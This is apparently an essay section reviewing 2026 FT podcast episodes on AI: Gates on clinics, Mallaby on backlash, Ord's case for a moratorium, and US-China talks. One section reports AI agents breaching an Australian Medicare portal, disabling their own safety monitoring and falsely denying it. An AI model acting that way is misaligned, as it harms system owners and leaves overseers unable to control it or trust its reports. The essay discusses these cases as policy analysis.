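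## 2026: public backlash, the risk of extinction and great-power diplomacy

*The battle for AI supremacy* had presented AI as a contest between two countries. Rachman's guests in 2026 raised other concerns, from child deaths in Africa to human extinction. By the autumn, the US and China were also discussing the dangers of AI with each other, while still competing for the lead.

### Gates and the African clinics

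The year's first AI episode, *Bill Gates* (2026), came out on 29 January and lasted 21 minutes, with Rachman and Gates speaking in Davos. According to *Bill Gates on AI, aid cuts and the fear of speaking out*, a summary of the FT transcript, Gates said child deaths had recently risen after decades of decline and linked the rise to donor cuts and disrupted primary care.

Gates presented AI partly as a remedy. His foundation and OpenAI had just announced a project to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics, starting in Rwanda. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) puts the commitment at $50 million "in funding and technology", or $50,000 a clinic. Some of that will presumably be software rather than cash.

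There is some evidence that such tools help. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits and found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, but they found no clear improvement in how patients fared afterwards. Gates also told Rachman that philanthropy can't replace government funding, and $50 million is tiny compared with the aid cuts he criticised.

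Gates also talked about the "more destabilising uses" of AI, according to the episode description, which gives no examples. Two later guests spent whole episodes on AI's dangers.

### Mallaby on why people are worried

On 28 May Rachman interviewed Sebastian Mallaby for *The backlash against AI*. Mallaby had written *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Demis Hassabis and his company, Google DeepMind. According to the Financial Times description, they discussed why people are worried and what governments can do. The description doesn't include Mallaby's answers, so the account below draws on other interviews he gave about the book and on his own podcast.

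One worry is job losses. Mallaby thinks AI may bring great abundance over 20 to 40 years, but that large economic shocks will probably come first. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of his June interview with Tim Ferriss, says he compared these shocks to the "China shock", when cheap Chinese imports put many American factories out of business. Economists have estimated that those imports eliminated between 2 million and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. That was less than 2 per cent of American employment, but the losses were concentrated in particular towns, and the resentment helped turn both parties against free trade. If AI displaces more people, and faster, the political backlash could be much stronger.

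The other worry is catastrophe. In The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?*, Mallaby lists cyberattacks, new biological weapons and "terminator risk", the risk that an AI system turns against humans. He says he didn't really believe in the last one at first, but took it more seriously as he reported the book.

### Why the labs don't slow down

Many of the people building AI say they share these fears. The political scientist Yascha Mounk raised this puzzle with Mallaby, noting that some of the major efforts to advance AI began as attempts to understand it.

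Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because they didn't want Google to control AI. In 2021 a group of senior OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic, which they intended to be more careful. Each group had reasons to think AI would be safer in its own hands, but each new company added another competitor.

Hassabis himself said at an event co-hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he worries about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs. A lab that spends six more months on testing may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't, so even a company that would like everyone to slow down has a reason not to go first. Hassabis wants "smart regulation" that can keep pace with the technology. Rules that bind every lab in a country would ease the problem there, but American rules don't bind Chinese labs,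 and governments, like companies, have a reason not to slow down first. One article the FT recommended with the episode was headlined "Pope's appeal can't change the AI race's risky logic".

### The AI trilemma

Mallaby's view of what governments should do starts from a conflict between three goals, which he describes in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, an episode of his own podcast. He says American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive. If Washington leaves the companies alone, they can move fast against Chinese rivals, but people stay anxious. If it takes close control of the labs, it may reassure people and keep the best models away from China, but research will probably suffer.

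Mallaby has little faith in Washington's piecemeal fixes. According to Shortform's summary, he argues for a responsible middle way. In *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, he also discussed the prospects for co-operation with China and a trend towards greater government control of AI.

Open-weight models make a middle way harder to find. Another article on the FT's list reported that people had stripped the guardrails from Meta and Google models in minutes. Control over the big labs wouldn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

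The trilemma describes American policy well, but its goals may conflict less than it implies. If wide adoption decides the contest, as Caiwei Chen argued in November 2025, a government that gives people good reason to trust AI also helps its companies compete. The word "quell" also implies that the public's anxiety is an obstacle. *AI's existential crisis*, by two Oxford professors (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026), instead argues that the public funds and fuels AI and should demand more from the companies than promises of economic growth.

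The backlash was still growing in the autumn. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that prominent figures in technology and politics spent weeks calling for stricter regulation before the two countries announced new talks on AI in late September. The FT's description of Rachman's October episode on AI mentions "a new wave of fear about the future of humanity". These are signs of the mood among politicians, executives and journalists, but they don't show what the wider public would give up to slow AI down.

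### Ord's case for a moratorium

Toby Ord came back at the start of October for *Could AI really end humanity?*. In 2023 the FT had followed scientists' warnings of catastrophe with an interview about regulation, but this time Rachman discussed both subjects with Ord. The episode description mentions recent safety incidents and industry warnings, and raises the question of whether governments can still regulate AI effectively or have left it too late. The further reading included an article on Anthropic's share prospectus, which warned of "existential risks to humanity", and another on Donald Trump's praise for the industry's "self-regulation".

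Ord set out his current views at length to Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He is less convinced than many people in the field that dramatic change is close. He thinks that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI systems that improve their successors probably won't cause an "intelligence explosion".

An explosion requires each round of improvement to come faster than the last. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit into two years, until a physical limit was reached. But research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If that happens as quickly as AI speeds up the work, each round still takes about a year and there is no explosion.

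Ord's "probably" allows for the other outcome, and he thinks even a moderate speed-up would matter a great deal. In the same interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues that humanity has established neither the safety nor the legitimacy it would need to create superintelligence. On safety, he points out that a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. On legitimacy, he says Silicon Valley, or even the West, shouldn't decide before most of the world has seriously considered the question, and that building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

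He therefore wants a moratorium on superintelligence and a US–China deal that each side can verify. He hasn't settled where to draw the line, but he offers several options:

- A capability ceiling would forbid systems above a certain level. It would depend on tests that developers couldn't game.
- A speed limit would cap how much more capable AI could become each year. It would need similar tests and an agreed scale.
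- Limits on the compute and tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) used for AI research would address self-improvement directly. Inspectors would have to know what a lab was doing with its chips as well as how many it had.

### What Ord changed after 2020

Ord still thinks, as he did in *The Precipice*, that even a low estimate of the risk justifies action. The 1 per cent in his newer argument is a deliberately low figure, not a new estimate.

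A moratorium would also address his old worry that developers who think the danger is small will go ahead, because the decision would no longer be theirs.

*The Precipice* recommended research on making AI safe and asked governments to explore international rules for it. Ord now proposes a much stronger remedy: he wants governments to forbid a whole class of system, at least for a time. His position probably changed because large companies were openly trying to build superintelligence by 2026, whereas in 2020 it was something that might arrive this century. He had already said that the companies' competition and the goal-seeking behaviour of newer models worried him.

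Ord also puts more emphasis on consent than he did in 2020. Proof that a superintelligent system was safe would have answered most of his worries about AI then, but he now thinks its developer would still need the world's agreement.

### Objections to the moratorium

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story that its technology could destroy humanity. Companies can benefit from this story because a technology that powerful sounds worth investing in. But that incentive doesn't explain Ord's argument. He made it before ChatGPT existed, and his remedy would stop companies from building the technology they are raising money for.

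People outside the industry have also started to take the question seriously. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says he used to worry more about climate change and doesn't know how much to worry about AI. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute whose founder, Jacob Tsimerman, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers writes that Tsimerman readily admits an international treaty to slow AI would probably achieve far more than mathematicians can.

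A more serious difficulty is that people could die during a delay whom superintelligence would have saved. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year moratorium would lead to 60 million more deaths, not far short of the 80 million in Ord's example. At a 1 per cent risk the choice is therefore close, unless future generations count as well, as Ord thinks they should. His 2020 estimate of 10 per cent would clearly favour delay. In either case, delay only helps if people use the time to make the technology safer.

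The strongest objection to Ord's proposed moratorium is that one government might comply while the other cheated. The cheating side would then get superintelligence first, which is arguably worse than having no agreement. The proposal therefore depends on verification, and on whether Washington and Beijing would accept it.

### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its agents had misbehaved. In June, one of them breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

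On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases support part of Ord's argument. In 2020 he had to reason from first principles that a system pursuing a goal might deceive people and get around their controls. Now there are examples, though none came close to a loss of control over the future. An agent that removes an obstacle to finish a task also doesn't necessarily want power. The Australian case counts against relying on self-regulation, because a government went about three months without knowing that a foreign company's agent had broken into one of its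 systems.

### What Shenzhen produced

In November Rachman spoke to Evan Medeiros of Georgetown University, who once ran China policy in Barack Obama's White House. Xi Jinping, Trump and Vladimir Putin had just held their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its description of the episode, the FT asks whether there was any substance behind the symbolism. It lists technology among the tensions between the US and China but doesn't mention AI.

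The three-way meeting produced nothing on AI. The four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) concern the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risks. In *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin*, Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani (2026) found "more symbolism than substance" in the three governments' accounts.

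Trump's separate meeting with Xi achieved a little more. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. But according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. That is a much weaker promise, because a commander could launch an operation and then let drones choose their own targets. The agreement would extend a principle from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it would not limit what either country's labs can build.

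Xi visited the White House in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "AI", while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A hotline could still be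 valuable if an agent from one country broke into the other's systems, but it falls far short of a deal that inspectors could verify.

The chip dispute shows how hard verification would be. Three days before the summit, the US restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) mentions reports that smugglers were also diverting Nvidia chips to China through Southeast Asia. A limit on compute would require both governments to know where the chips are, and Washington was struggling to track chips it had already tried to control.

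### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that he had warned AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

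Burnham shares Ord's concern about self-improving AI, and the G20 includes both the US and China. But Burnham's proposal neither caps AI capability nor includes a moratorium, and governments could endorse human control while disagreeing about what it requires. The Shenzhen agreement suggests that they would. Independent checks are the most promising part of the proposal, because a verified deal would need inspectors of some kind. According to Business Quarter, Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so Britain may have to ask other countries for commitments it hasn't yet put into its own law.
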